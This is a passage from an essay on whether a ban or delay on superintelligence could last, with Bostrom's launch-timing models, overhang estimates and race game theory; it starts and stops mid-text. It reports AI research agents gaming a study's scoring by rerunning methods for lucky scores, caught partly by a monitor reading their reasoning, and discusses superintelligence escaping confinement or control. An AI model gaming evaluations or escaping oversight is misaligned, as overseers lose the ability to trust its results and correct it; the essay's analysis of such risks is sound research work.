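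Someone who thinks no stable state exists has to show that the yearly risk of a ban failing stays above some minimum, or at least falls very slowly, not just that any ban could fail in any year.

Nobody knows *h*, the yearly chance that a ban on superintelligence would fail, so the longer a ban lasts, the more reason there is to think *h* is low. Suppose *h* is equally likely to be 5 percent or 0.1 percent. A new ban then has a 51 percent chance of lasting 50 years. If it does, *h* is probably 0.1 percent, and the ban has an 89 percent chance of lasting another 50.

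### Would superintelligence keep getting cheaper to build?

The yearly risk, *h*, depends heavily on how many organisations could build superintelligence. If five could, and each has a 0.2 percent chance of doing so in a given year if nobody stops it, *h* is about 1 percent. With 500 such organisations, it would be about 63 percent. Inspectors who stopped 99 of every 100 attempts would bring it back to about 1 percent.

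As better algorithms reduce the compute needed to build superintelligence, more groups become able to build it. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, from the research group AI Impacts, predicts that algorithmic progress would slow dramatically during a long pause, because money and talent would move to other industries. Nuclear power may be a precedent. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, the cost of nuclear plants at first followed the usual pattern, falling by a constant fraction each time total capacity doubled. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition raised construction costs, and engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build cheaply. Countries that build new plants today still use designs from before 1970.

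This suggests that a technology gets cheaper because people keep working on it, so the first premise partly assumes that restraint has already failed. But a ban on superintelligence wouldn't stop all the relevant work. Companies would still want better chips for other purposes, and scientists would keep learning about brains and statistics. This is how Bostrom expected neglected technologies to become easy. To last for centuries, a ban would probably have to cover some of this work too, and it would then start to resemble the broad relinquishment that Kurzweil thought unworkable.

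Superintelligence could also turn out to be impossible, as Vinge allowed. Progress in AI since 1993 makes this a poor thing to count on.

### Who gains from a system they can't control?

The second premise seems obvious if superintelligence does what its builder wants. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, considers the case where it doesn't in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She argues that if a kind of AI would do its creators far more harm than good, no deep economic force pulls anyone to make it. She compares this to eating sand. The whole world coordinates on eating hardly any sand without a treaty, because almost everyone understands that eating it is a bad idea.

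She acknowledges exceptions. Some people might build a ruinous system by mistake. Others might knowingly take the risk because the harm would come later and they care a lot about a chance of scientific success. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post about artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), adds that the prize doesn't have to be real as long as the decision-makers believe in it.

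The first atomic bomb shows how people can behave when a project might destroy everything. Joy recounts that a calculation by Edward Teller made the physicists worry that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the danger at three in a million, and they went ahead with the test. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) supposes that the danger had been 1 percent and that settling the question would have taken ten more years. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Germany was close to a bomb and that Hitler wouldn't stop for a 1 percent risk.

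Self-interest also protects the world only if every group that could build superintelligence judges the danger correctly. If there are ten such groups, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that its own system is safe, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one goes ahead. The outcome for everyone therefore depends on the most optimistic group. This suggests that clear public evidence of danger would reduce *h* a great deal, since it would make every group less likely to make this mistake.

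If researchers learned to control superintelligence reliably, its builder would have much to gain, and most people would lose their reason for restraint. Grace's argument can therefore support a stable state only while the control problem remains unsolved and nearly everyone able to build superintelligence knows it. Once the problem was solved, a permanent ban would have to rest on other fears, for example that whoever controlled superintelligence would have too much power.

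### Has restraint ever lasted?

The third premise is partly a claim about history, and people have held back more often than Vinge's argument would predict. Grace lists valuable technologies that people have barely pursued, or pursued much more slowly than they could have, because of worries about safety or ethics. Some of the delays did great harm. From the 1970s to the 2000s, the American drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

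Progress can be slow even when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but no one seriously tried to develop a drug from it until 1939, although infections were killing around 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think.

Human cloning is probably the most encouraging case. Grace notes that countries barely pursue cloning or genetically modifying people, even though they have no explicit agreement and she thinks it would make them more competitive. When a researcher in China edited the genes of babies, the authorities imprisoned him. AI Impacts adds that nobody has cloned the most effective soldiers. But the temptation is fairly weak, because a government would have to wait about two decades for a cloned soldier to grow up, and the advantage is uncertain. The Chinese researcher also went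 to prison only after the babies were born, which would have been too late if he had been building superintelligence.

Biological weapons are a much less reassuring precedent. Joy called the American decision to give them up a "shining example" of relinquishment. The United States acted alone and without preconditions, because it realised that the weapons took enormous effort to create but rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972, and today no country openly has a programme. But the Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly kept developing the weapons, as Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992.

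The convention did not provide for routine inspections, so its failure is better evidence about promises than about treaties with inspectors. It still shows that a government may sign a ban because it expects others to obey, and then see secret work as more valuable because they do. The world survived this breach because nobody used the weapons on a large scale, but it might not recover if someone secretly built a superintelligence.

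Whether restraint on nuclear weapons has succeeded depends on whether the aim was to prevent their spread or their use in war. About ten countries have them, according to AI Impacts, and many more could. The United States was first in 1945, so a new country has joined roughly every nine years, which would be a yearly failure rate of about 11 percent. No country has used them in war since 1945. AI Impacts also thinks test bans probably helped stop the weapons from getting ever more powerful, since the largest nuclear test was in 1961.

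The number of countries that get superintelligence is the more relevant measure for a ban, because a single system may be enough to cause disaster. AI Impacts makes the same point by comparing AI with nuclear power. Two reactors carry about twice the risk of one, so a regulator can do a good job without stopping every reactor. If one AI system could endanger the whole world, regulation as successful as that of nuclear power would still be inadequate.

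*Why AGI is not like climate change* gives other reasons nuclear restraint may not carry over to AI. A country that suffers a nuclear attack can strike back, but it might have no way to retaliate against a rival that reached superintelligence first. The post also argues, as Anthropic does, that AI work is harder to detect and leaves less time to build institutions.

### What made restraint work

AI Impacts studied three cases: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate) and trials that infect volunteers to test vaccines. Social norms mattered in all of them. A drug company that infected volunteers against the rules would pay a fine and also lose its standing in medicine. Regulators also had more reason to block than to approve, since people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. Opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima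 disaster, which suggests that a serious AI accident could strengthen a ban for decades.

Geoengineering shows that such norms can be powerful and fragile. AI Impacts puts the possible benefits at $1–10 trillion a year and the costs at only $1–10 billion, yet scientists and activists have effectively prevented the experiments that would have to come first. For a long time, climate scientists hardly wrote about geoengineering. Then the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and two years later the number of papers had increased more than twentyfold. A norm that a small community upholds can change quickly when one respected member rejects it. Even so, nobody has yet used geoengineering on a large scale.

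AI Impacts' biggest doubt about these cases is whether anyone was really tempted. Society would gain from more nuclear power, but much of the gain would be better public health, which no company could charge for. AI companies, by contrast, expect to keep a large share of what their systems earn. One reader argued in a comment on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* that the economic benefits of AI are also much easier to realise than those of nuclear power, because a company can train and deploy a system within a year. Politicians would therefore find it harder to support strict rules.

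Counting successes on such lists would give a biased estimate of *h*, because AI Impacts and Grace looked for cases in which restraint had worked. There may also be a bias in the other direction. Matthijs Maas, whom *List #1* quotes, argues that people probably underestimate how common restraint is, because technologies that nobody deployed are hard to study.

The cases also provide little evidence about very long periods. AI Impacts notes that most of its evidence is for pauses of about 50 years. A restraint with a 5 percent chance of failing each year has only an 8 percent chance of lasting that long, so a 50-year success is good evidence that the yearly rate was lower. But the chance of lasting 50 years is 61 percent if the rate is 1 percent and 95 percent if it is 0.1 percent, so one success is only weak evidence for the lower of these two rates. Over 1,000 years, a restraint would almost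 certainly fail at the 1 percent rate but would have a 37 percent chance of surviving at the 0.1 percent rate.

History is therefore evidence against the claim that valuable technologies always arrive as soon as they can. But it can't show whether any restraint will last forever, and the closest military parallels are discouraging.

### Could anyone undo it?

Restraint has to last indefinitely, because it fails as soon as one builder succeeds. This matters most if nobody can reverse a breach. South Africa built nuclear weapons and later dismantled them, with little effect on the rest of the world. Vinge thought that superintelligence would be different, because confining it was impractical. He imagined a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that led to freedom, given what would feel to them like years.

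The premise is plausible but not certain. Software is easy to copy, and a system that had spread across the internet would be very hard to remove. But inspectors might discover a new superintelligence before it escaped, and some systems might not try to escape. If enforcers could reverse half of all breaches, the yearly risk of a permanent failure would halve. They would still have to watch anyone who had learned how to build the system.

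A collapse, the other possible ending, would have to be very severe to prevent superintelligence permanently. Survivors of a lesser one could rebuild and face the same choice again. Bostrom thinks an endless cycle of collapse and recovery would require a finely balanced cause, strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but never strong enough to wipe out the species. He expects such a cycle would eventually end.

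Some people think a world without advanced AI would collapse or decay fairly soon. AI Impacts quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said in 2022 that either we make AI go well "or we wait for the asteroid to hit". It also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who put the risk that AI destroys the world at about 20 percent. He thought that without AI there was at least a 50 percent chance of death or severe decline within a century, from causes such as engineered diseases and failing institutions. AI Impacts agrees that these problems are real but doesn't think the risk from them is close to 50 percent. It also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the existential risk from asteroids over the next century is about one in a million.

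### A world authority

One way to reduce *h* is to have fewer independent powers that could break a ban. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) defines a singleton as a world in which one agency has the final say over everyone else, can prevent any threat to its supremacy, and can effectively control the most important features of its territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. It could also be ruled by a superintelligent machine, but that would require building superintelligence.

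Any singleton can solve global coordination problems. It would have no rival to race against, so much of the pressure that Vinge described would disappear. Bostrom thought that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent challengers. In that case, *h* would fall towards zero.

The same stability makes a singleton dangerous. If one country adopts a ruinous system today, its people can leave, other countries can overtake it or intervene, and more successful societies can inspire reform. None of these remedies would work against a bad singleton. Nora Belrose, whom AI Impacts quotes, fears that a world government strong enough to enforce a ban on AI would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which she considers an existential catastrophe in itself. Someone who supports a ban to protect humanity's future has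 to weigh this risk against the ban's benefits.

A world government would also have to resist building superintelligence itself. It would have no foreign rival to fear, but it might want superintelligence to cure disease or to watch its own citizens, and it would have the resources to build it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom identifies two capacities that the world lacks and that could help protect civilisation from very destructive technologies. One is policing so effective that almost no individual or small group could carry out a forbidden act. The other is global governance that makes states cooperate even when they have strong incentives not to. A lasting ban would need the policing only once small groups could build superintelligence. As long as building it takes huge data centres, cooperation between a few governments might be enough.

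### Treaties and ordinary regulation

A treaty leaves many governments in place, so there is less danger if one of them becomes tyrannical, but a treaty is also easier to break. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty was meant to last for decades, and its limits would need to be tightened repeatedly. Matthew Barnett, another critic whom AI Impacts quotes, thinks an indefinite pause would eventually fail without a worldwide police state. According to AI Impacts, he accepts that existing institutions might sustain a pause for 50 years, but thinks 1,000 years would take something more dramatic.

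AI Impacts doubts that a police state would last any longer than normal regulation. In its view, an institution survives for 1,000 years only if each generation convinces the next that it is worth keeping, and a police state won't last if even its elite stop believing in it. This seems right, but the chance of success in each generation has to be very high. If each generation has a 95 percent chance of keeping the ban, the ban has only a 13 percent chance of surviving forty generations, or about 1,000 years. At 99.9 percent per generation, its chance rises to 96 percent.

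Belief in a ban might become that strong. In many societies, taboos against slavery and cannibalism have become much stronger than enforcement alone could have made them, though both practices have survived in places. But if a ban on superintelligence succeeded, there would be no disaster to show why it was needed. After 300 years of living safely without superintelligence, people might wonder whether their ancestors had exaggerated the danger.

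### The long reflection

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity first reduce the risk of destroying itself to a low level and keep it there. It would then begin a "long reflection", a period in which people work out what kind of future would be best before they do anything irreversible. They could decide at the end to build superintelligence, so the proposal doesn't require refusing it permanently.

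This is easier to defend than a permanent ban, because the restraint only has to last until people have finished reflecting. If that took 100 years, a 0.1 percent yearly risk of the restraint failing would give about a 90 percent chance of success. If it took 1,000 years, the yearly risk would have to be 0.01 percent for the same chance. Restraint might also be easier to maintain when people know that it has a purpose and could end.

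But someone would have to decide when the reflection was over, and whoever had that power could end it early or extend it for ever. People might also never agree about what is best. A group that expected to lose the argument would have a reason to build superintelligence before the rest of the world decided. The reflection would therefore need either a powerful authority or very widespread willingness to wait, and it would share the dangers of whichever it relied on. Meanwhile, people would go without whatever benefits superintelligence could bring, including cures for diseases that would kill them.

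### Would several superintelligences be stable?

Even if every restraint eventually fails, the world after superintelligence would not necessarily be more stable. Several countries might each have their own superintelligence, for example. Bostrom lists problems that may be unsolvable when many independent powers exist, such as arms races, a race to colonise space that uses up common resources, and evolutionary pressures that lead to terrible outcomes. Greater intelligence would not necessarily solve these problems.

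A balance between rivals would also depend on whether the leader tends to pull further ahead. In the growth model that Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI research, two systems with equal compute improve at rates that depend on λ − β, the gain from extra research effort minus the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If λ − β is 0.2, a system with software twice as good as its rival's improves 15 percent faster, so the gap widens. If λ − β is −0.2, the leader improves 13 percent more slowly and the rival catches up. The best estimates of λ and β are close together, so we can't use the model to predict whether the gap would widen or close.

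If leads do grow, a country falling behind may want to attack while it still can. *Why AGI is not like climate change* suggests that theft, cyberattacks and public model weights could keep any winner from staying ahead. They might preserve a rough balance, but it is unlikely to be peaceful, and they would also give more actors access to superintelligence.

Bostrom describes two peaceful ways many powers could come to act together. All sufficiently advanced cultures might arrive at the same values. Or, if followers of a moral code can monitor who complies, the code might spread because they treat one another better than outsiders, until joining is in everyone's interest. Either outcome would count as a singleton in his broad sense, and he thinks it more likely than not that a singleton of some kind will eventually form.

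Building superintelligence may therefore not remove the need for global coordination. Preventing conflict between several superintelligences would require a lasting arrangement, as would preventing anyone from building one. Critics are right to worry about the authority a permanent ban might require, but they also have to explain how building superintelligence would avoid creating a similar authority, or one that no human could remove.

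## If a delay must end, what is it worth?

If no stable state without superintelligence exists, every delay must end. Delay could still be worthwhile, because the date superintelligence arrives may affect how well things go, including the chance that it kills everyone. Similarly, someone who will eventually need a dangerous operation may do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon.

If waiting didn't change the odds, there would be little to gain from it. People would live a little longer before a catastrophe, but if superintelligence went well, some people would die waiting for its benefits. So a delay pays if

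fall in the chance of catastrophe × what is at stake > cost of waiting

The answer depends a great deal on whether we count only people now alive or everyone who might ever live.

### For people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026). That is 62 million a year, or about 0.75 percent of humanity. Suppose superintelligence would end these deaths if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly. A year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of killing everyone by at least about 0.75 percentage points. The exact threshold is a little lower, because superintelligence would have prevented that year's deaths only if it went well. If the risk is 20 percent, the threshold is about 0.6 points.

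Many of the people who die each year are old, so the threshold also depends on how much longer they could have lived. An average person would lose about 40 years in a catastrophe. If superintelligence gave those who would otherwise die this year only ten more years each, their deaths would count a quarter as much, and the threshold would fall to about 0.2 points. If it could reverse ageing, the old would have as much to lose as the young, and the threshold would stay near 0.75. The threshold would also be lower if narrower medical AI could prevent some of the deaths without superintelligence.

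### For everyone who might ever live

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered what humanity loses by settling space later. On his most conservative estimate, every second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, loses more than ten trillion potential lives. He still concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could cause would last years or decades. If civilisation has a billion years ahead of it, starting ten million years late loses 1 percent of the total. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of over ten million years.

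At that rate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. But other dangers continue during the delay. If war, disease and everything else had a 0.1 percent chance of destroying civilisation each year, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points, a million times more. A delay could also become permanent, which could be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition if it drastically limited what humanity could become. From this standpoint, these added risks are the main drawbacks of delay, and the lost time hardly matters.

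The argument assumes that failing to create happy people is a loss. Someone who cares only about people who already exist can reject that. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that such a person would have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe, and should put more weight on speed. In his 2026 paper, he works out that balance, leaving future generations aside.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch

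Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. He assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching now then increases life expectancy if the risk that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

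These striking figures tell us little about delay, because they leave out the option of launching later. In the next version of the model, people die at a yearly rate *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one, and safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe at a rate *r*. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

If the risk starts at *p*₀, above *p*\*, the best wait is ln(*p*₀/*p*\*) / *r* years. The table gives some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile. A yearly fall of 10 percent means that a risk of 20 percent becomes 18 percent after a year.

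| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is often pointless if safety progress is very slow, and it soon becomes unnecessary if progress is very fast. The longest waits are justified when the initial risk is high and safety progress is moderate.

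However, the model probably recommends launching too early. Bostrom sets the death rate, *m*₀, at 2.5 percent a year, which gives people an average of 40 years left to live. But most of those deaths come late in life, and about 0.75 percent of humanity now dies each year. With that figure, and risk falling by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 6 percent instead of 19. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best wait is about 11 years instead of 8 months. This overstates the wait somewhat, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but the best wait still depends heavily on the death rate in the next few years.

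The results also depend on how people value their future. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, it is best to launch at once in the basic model. If people value each year of life 3 percent less than the year before, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, it is best to launch at once. Adding a typical aversion to gambling with one's lifespan makes the best wait 4.4 years.

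People's interests also differ. Old or seriously ill people have less time to wait, and people with miserable lives have less to lose. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would usually favour an earlier launch.

### A short pause near the end

So far the model has treated every year of safety work as equally useful. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they have a system capable enough to launch, because they can test it directly and use it to help with safety work. In his main scenarios, risk then falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about three and a half months and 25 percent a year for the next twelve months. After that, the rate drops to 5 or 10 percent a year, and eventually to 2 percent.

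In one scenario, such a system is five years away and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best pause after the system exists is about nine months. I calculate from his rates that the five years of earlier work reduce the risk from 20 to 15.5 percent, and the nine-month pause reduces it to 9.4 percent.

If people could also choose how quickly to reach that point, the best plan in the model is to skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years. The risk at launch would be about 10.5 percent, only slightly higher, and the benefits would arrive much sooner. Bostrom summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

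The advice depends heavily on the assumed burst of safety progress, which nobody has observed. It also assumes that people can stop between building the system and launching it. With recursive self-improvement, that gap might be short, and a system could escape or help build its successor before it is launched. Clark (2026) describes the idea in *Import AI 445* as slowing "at the very end of the exponential" and calls it risky.

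### Does safety research need stronger models?

An early pause is worth little if researchers can't study the relevant dangers yet. Amodei likens trying to solve alignment using 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Those models couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree.

This judgement comes from someone whose company builds stronger models, but it seems right for at least some problems. Researchers could hardly have studied how hundreds of agents cooperate in an attack before agents were able to do it. That doesn't mean researchers need still stronger models now. A pause could let them work through the problems already found in current models, although some dangers may appear only in later models.

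### Can AI do the safety research?

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes and shared the score. The researchers rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities, and kept one benchmark hidden from the agents to check whether the improvements were real.

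The agents improved all ten behaviours. Anthropic reports that they closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The best methods also improved scores on the hidden benchmarks and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This suggests that some safety research can progress on weaker models and carry over to stronger ones.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the behaviours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents could pick the best of about 150 attempts. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, compared with 20 percent for the average human idea, but Anthropic says Claude's best method was only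 20 percent better than the best human one.

A separate trial produced the result most relevant to recursive self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, and in about 60 hours it found training data that closed 65 percent of the safety gap. Anthropic's full safety training closed 72 percent in the released Opus 4.8. So a weaker model can do useful safety work on a stronger one, at least when the two are close in ability and people can measure success.

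The check on general abilities was too imprecise to rule out side effects from the methods, and scores for following instructions fell for all ten behaviours, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a better score by chance. The monitor caught them partly through their written reasoning, which may not work on later models. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning, which AI companies use to make models more capable.

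Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of human researchers limits alignment progress, so AI labour could make each month of delay much more valuable. If AI made safety researchers four times as productive, a six-month pause would allow as much work as two years without AI. But AI also speeds up capability research. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, because the hardest failures may appear only when agents work for days, and testing for them takes many long runs. If they are right, progress at full speed would widen the gap between what models can do and what researchers can make safe. This is a good reason to slow capability research while letting safety researchers use the best models.

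### Would anyone use the time?

A company that pauses one activity may not put the freed staff and chips to good use. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, it moved much of the computing power to other models. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 employees to safety and security is more encouraging, but we can't infer from it how much those employees have reduced the risk.

Fist and Khan argue that any pacing policy should shift resources from the most dangerous AI research to two other kinds of work. The first makes further automation safer, for example by developing ways to control AI agents or using AI to repair widely used software. The second spreads useful AI tools through the rest of the economy. This shift could reduce the harm done by delay as well as the risk, because people would still get some of AI's benefits while they waited.

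Governments could waste the time too. Bostrom fears that badly designed rules would produce "safety theater", with companies filling in forms instead of reducing risks. A pause that comes too early could also seem pointless in hindsight and make people less willing to accept a later one. No long AI pause has taken place, so there is little direct evidence on how institutions would use one.

### Stored-up chips and ideas

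An overhang is a stock of chips or algorithms that developers build up during a pause and can use all at once when it ends. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year and software quality triples. If both continued during a two-year ban on large training runs, developers would have 11 times the chips and software 9 times as good, so their first run afterwards could effectively be about 98 times as powerful. They might reach nearly the level they would have reached without the ban, but nobody would have studied the models in between.

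This is close to the worst case, since researchers may need large training runs to find better algorithms, and investors may buy fewer chips if companies can't use them to train. Bostrom includes overhang in his list of ways a pause could backfire but doesn't estimate its size. Overhang is a stronger objection to a long ban on training alone than to one that also limits chips and research. Governments could reduce the danger by lifting the limits gradually, if they could still enforce them. At the same growth rates, a 90-day pause would store up only about a 1.8-fold increase.

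### Losing the lead to someone less careful

Suppose the leading developer's system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's has a 30 percent chance. A pause would cut the leader's risk to 8 percent but create a 20 percent chance that the rival overtakes it. The overall risk would then be 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 30, or 12.4 percent, which is higher than the 10 percent risk without a pause. In this example, a pause helps only if the chance of losing the lead is below about 9 percent.

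If the rival is equally careful, losing the lead does not increase the risk. A pause that also binds the rival removes most of the problem, though Bostrom warns that work could continue in secret or in countries that refuse to join. An exemption for national security could also push research into military projects with less outside oversight.

Bostrom finds a pause more attractive when the leader uses up only part of its lead, because such a pause needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The first three and a half months of a late pause, when he expects the fastest progress, might fit within such a lead. A pause of a year or more would need an agreement.

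Fist and Khan propose extending the American lead, but American companies might do that by speeding up the research that people want to slow. Better security avoids this problem because it slows rivals without making American models more capable.

### When to spend a limited pause

A late pause lets researchers study more relevant models with better AI assistance, but rivals may be close behind by then, and the most dangerous work may take only weeks. An early pause gives governments time to negotiate and build verification hardware, which could take years. They can do much of that while research continues, so if people will accept only a limited amount of delay, it seems best to start preparing now and save most of the pause for later.

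Waiting too long to pause is a serious danger, though, because nobody knows which generation of models will be the critical one. Suppose there are six more generations, a government can pause for a total of six months, and a pause helps only at one of them. At Bostrom's rates, a six-month pause at the right generation would cut the risk by 34 percent, and a one-month pause would cut it by 9.5 percent. Pausing for one month after every generation guarantees the 9.5 percent cut. A single six-month pause does better on average only if the government has more than a 28 percent chance of choosing the right generation, and a random guess has a 17 percent chance.

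This comparison may undervalue both options, since lessons from one generation could help with the next. Repeated pauses also let researchers check each model before it is used to build its successor, which is part of the case for Amodei's waiting period. But a short pause of fixed length may not leave enough time to fix a serious problem.

Bostrom models a more flexible approach in which researchers don't know how dangerous the system is and test it each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20 percent. The tests are weak, since a system with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe passes 80 percent of the time. Even so, deciding after each test whether to wait longer gives better results than fixing the length of the pause in advance. In the scenario where the system is five years away, testing extends the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the average risk at launch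 from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk.

The overall gains are small, at most 3.6 percent on Bostrom's measure of expected benefit, partly because he assumes weak tests. Better tests should make short pauses more valuable, but only if whoever controls the launch is willing to keep waiting when a model fails them.

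## Is the race to recursive self-improvement a Prisoner's Dilemma?

A developer that wants to keep testing its system may launch it anyway if it expects a rival to launch first. Many people conclude that the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does best by building superintelligence whatever the other does, although both would prefer that nobody built it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential argument of this kind about the United States and China in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. He called the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful", because any government alarmed enough to take the dangers seriously would also realise that being a few months behind could mean being behind permanently. Each government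 would therefore have a strong incentive to break an agreement and would fear that the other was about to. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have also started from the Prisoner's Dilemma, including Root (2026) in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*.

The incentive Aschenbrenner describes would make the race a Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas the fear alone would make it a Stag Hunt, in which enough reassurance could lead both governments to stop racing.

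The press often misses this distinction. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing view in the industry that progress may soon need to slow, but that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". That would be true in either game, because cooperating alone is the worst outcome in both. To tell the games apart, we need to know what a laboratory would do if all the others had stopped. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that racing "at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). These statements suggest a Stag Hunt, though such statements are easy to make.

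The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down, The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. China would not wait in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but in a Stag Hunt it would if it expected the American laboratories to keep waiting.

### Grace's three races

Katja Grace questioned the comparison with an arms race in her 2022 essay on slowing down AI. Grace described three games in which each player owns things worth 10 units and can build something at a cost of 1 unit:

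- In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other owns.
- In a "suicide race", both players lose everything if either of them builds.
- In a "safety-or-suicide race", there is a 50 percent chance of losing everything if anyone builds. Otherwise, the players carry on as in the arms race, so each payoff is halfway between those of the other two games.

| Payoff | What the player and the other do | Arms race | Suicide race | Safety-or-suicide race |
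|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | The player builds, the other doesn't | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| R | Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P | Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |
| S | The other builds, the player doesn't | −10 | −10 | −10 |

The arms race is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the suicide race, not building is the dominant strategy, because building can only add to a player's losses. In the safety-or-suicide race, each player does best by copying the other, which makes it a Stag Hunt.

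With her numbers, building alone is worth 9 − 20*p* on average, where *p* is the chance of destruction. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma when *p* is below 45 percent and a Stag Hunt when *p* is between 45 and 90 percent. Above 90 percent, not building is dominant, because a player whose rival builds will probably lose everything anyway and can at least save the cost. Grace stresses that she made the numbers up, and that human extinction would be far more than ten times as bad as the cost of the research. She concludes only that it is far from obvious that AI development is an arms race.

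In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace argues that people can race even when it isn't in their interest, so the fact that AI companies are racing, and say so themselves, doesn't show that racing is in theirs. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. A city shouldn't conclude that it needs a horse just because its neighbours are hurrying to get one. In Time in 2023, she made the related point that one side could get ahead and win an ordinary arms race, whereas the winner of this one may be the AI itself.

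### A model of winning, losing and doom

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, develops a more general version of the argument. The post replies to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety advocates, who had claimed that nuclear deterrence offers no lesson for AI. Countries can build nuclear weapons without using them, but Ash thought that building advanced AI would be the same as using it, so a country that didn't build it couldn't retaliate. He concluded that deterrence could work only if the chance of doom was well above 50 percent.

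The post replies that the danger of losing control deters countries as retaliation does. In a nuclear standoff, neither side strikes first because the other would retaliate and destroy it. A country that builds a superintelligence it can't control also destroys itself, even if no rival retaliates.

Let *p* be the chance that whoever builds superintelligence first loses control of it. W is the value of winning the race with the system under control, L is the value of losing to a rival whose system is under control, and D is the value of doom, which is negative. If neither side builds, nothing happens and both get 0. The model assumes that each side is equally likely to win if both race, that the first superintelligence settles the outcome for everyone, and that losing is as bad as winning is good (L = −W). The payoffs are

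T = (1 − *p*)W + *p*D

R = 0

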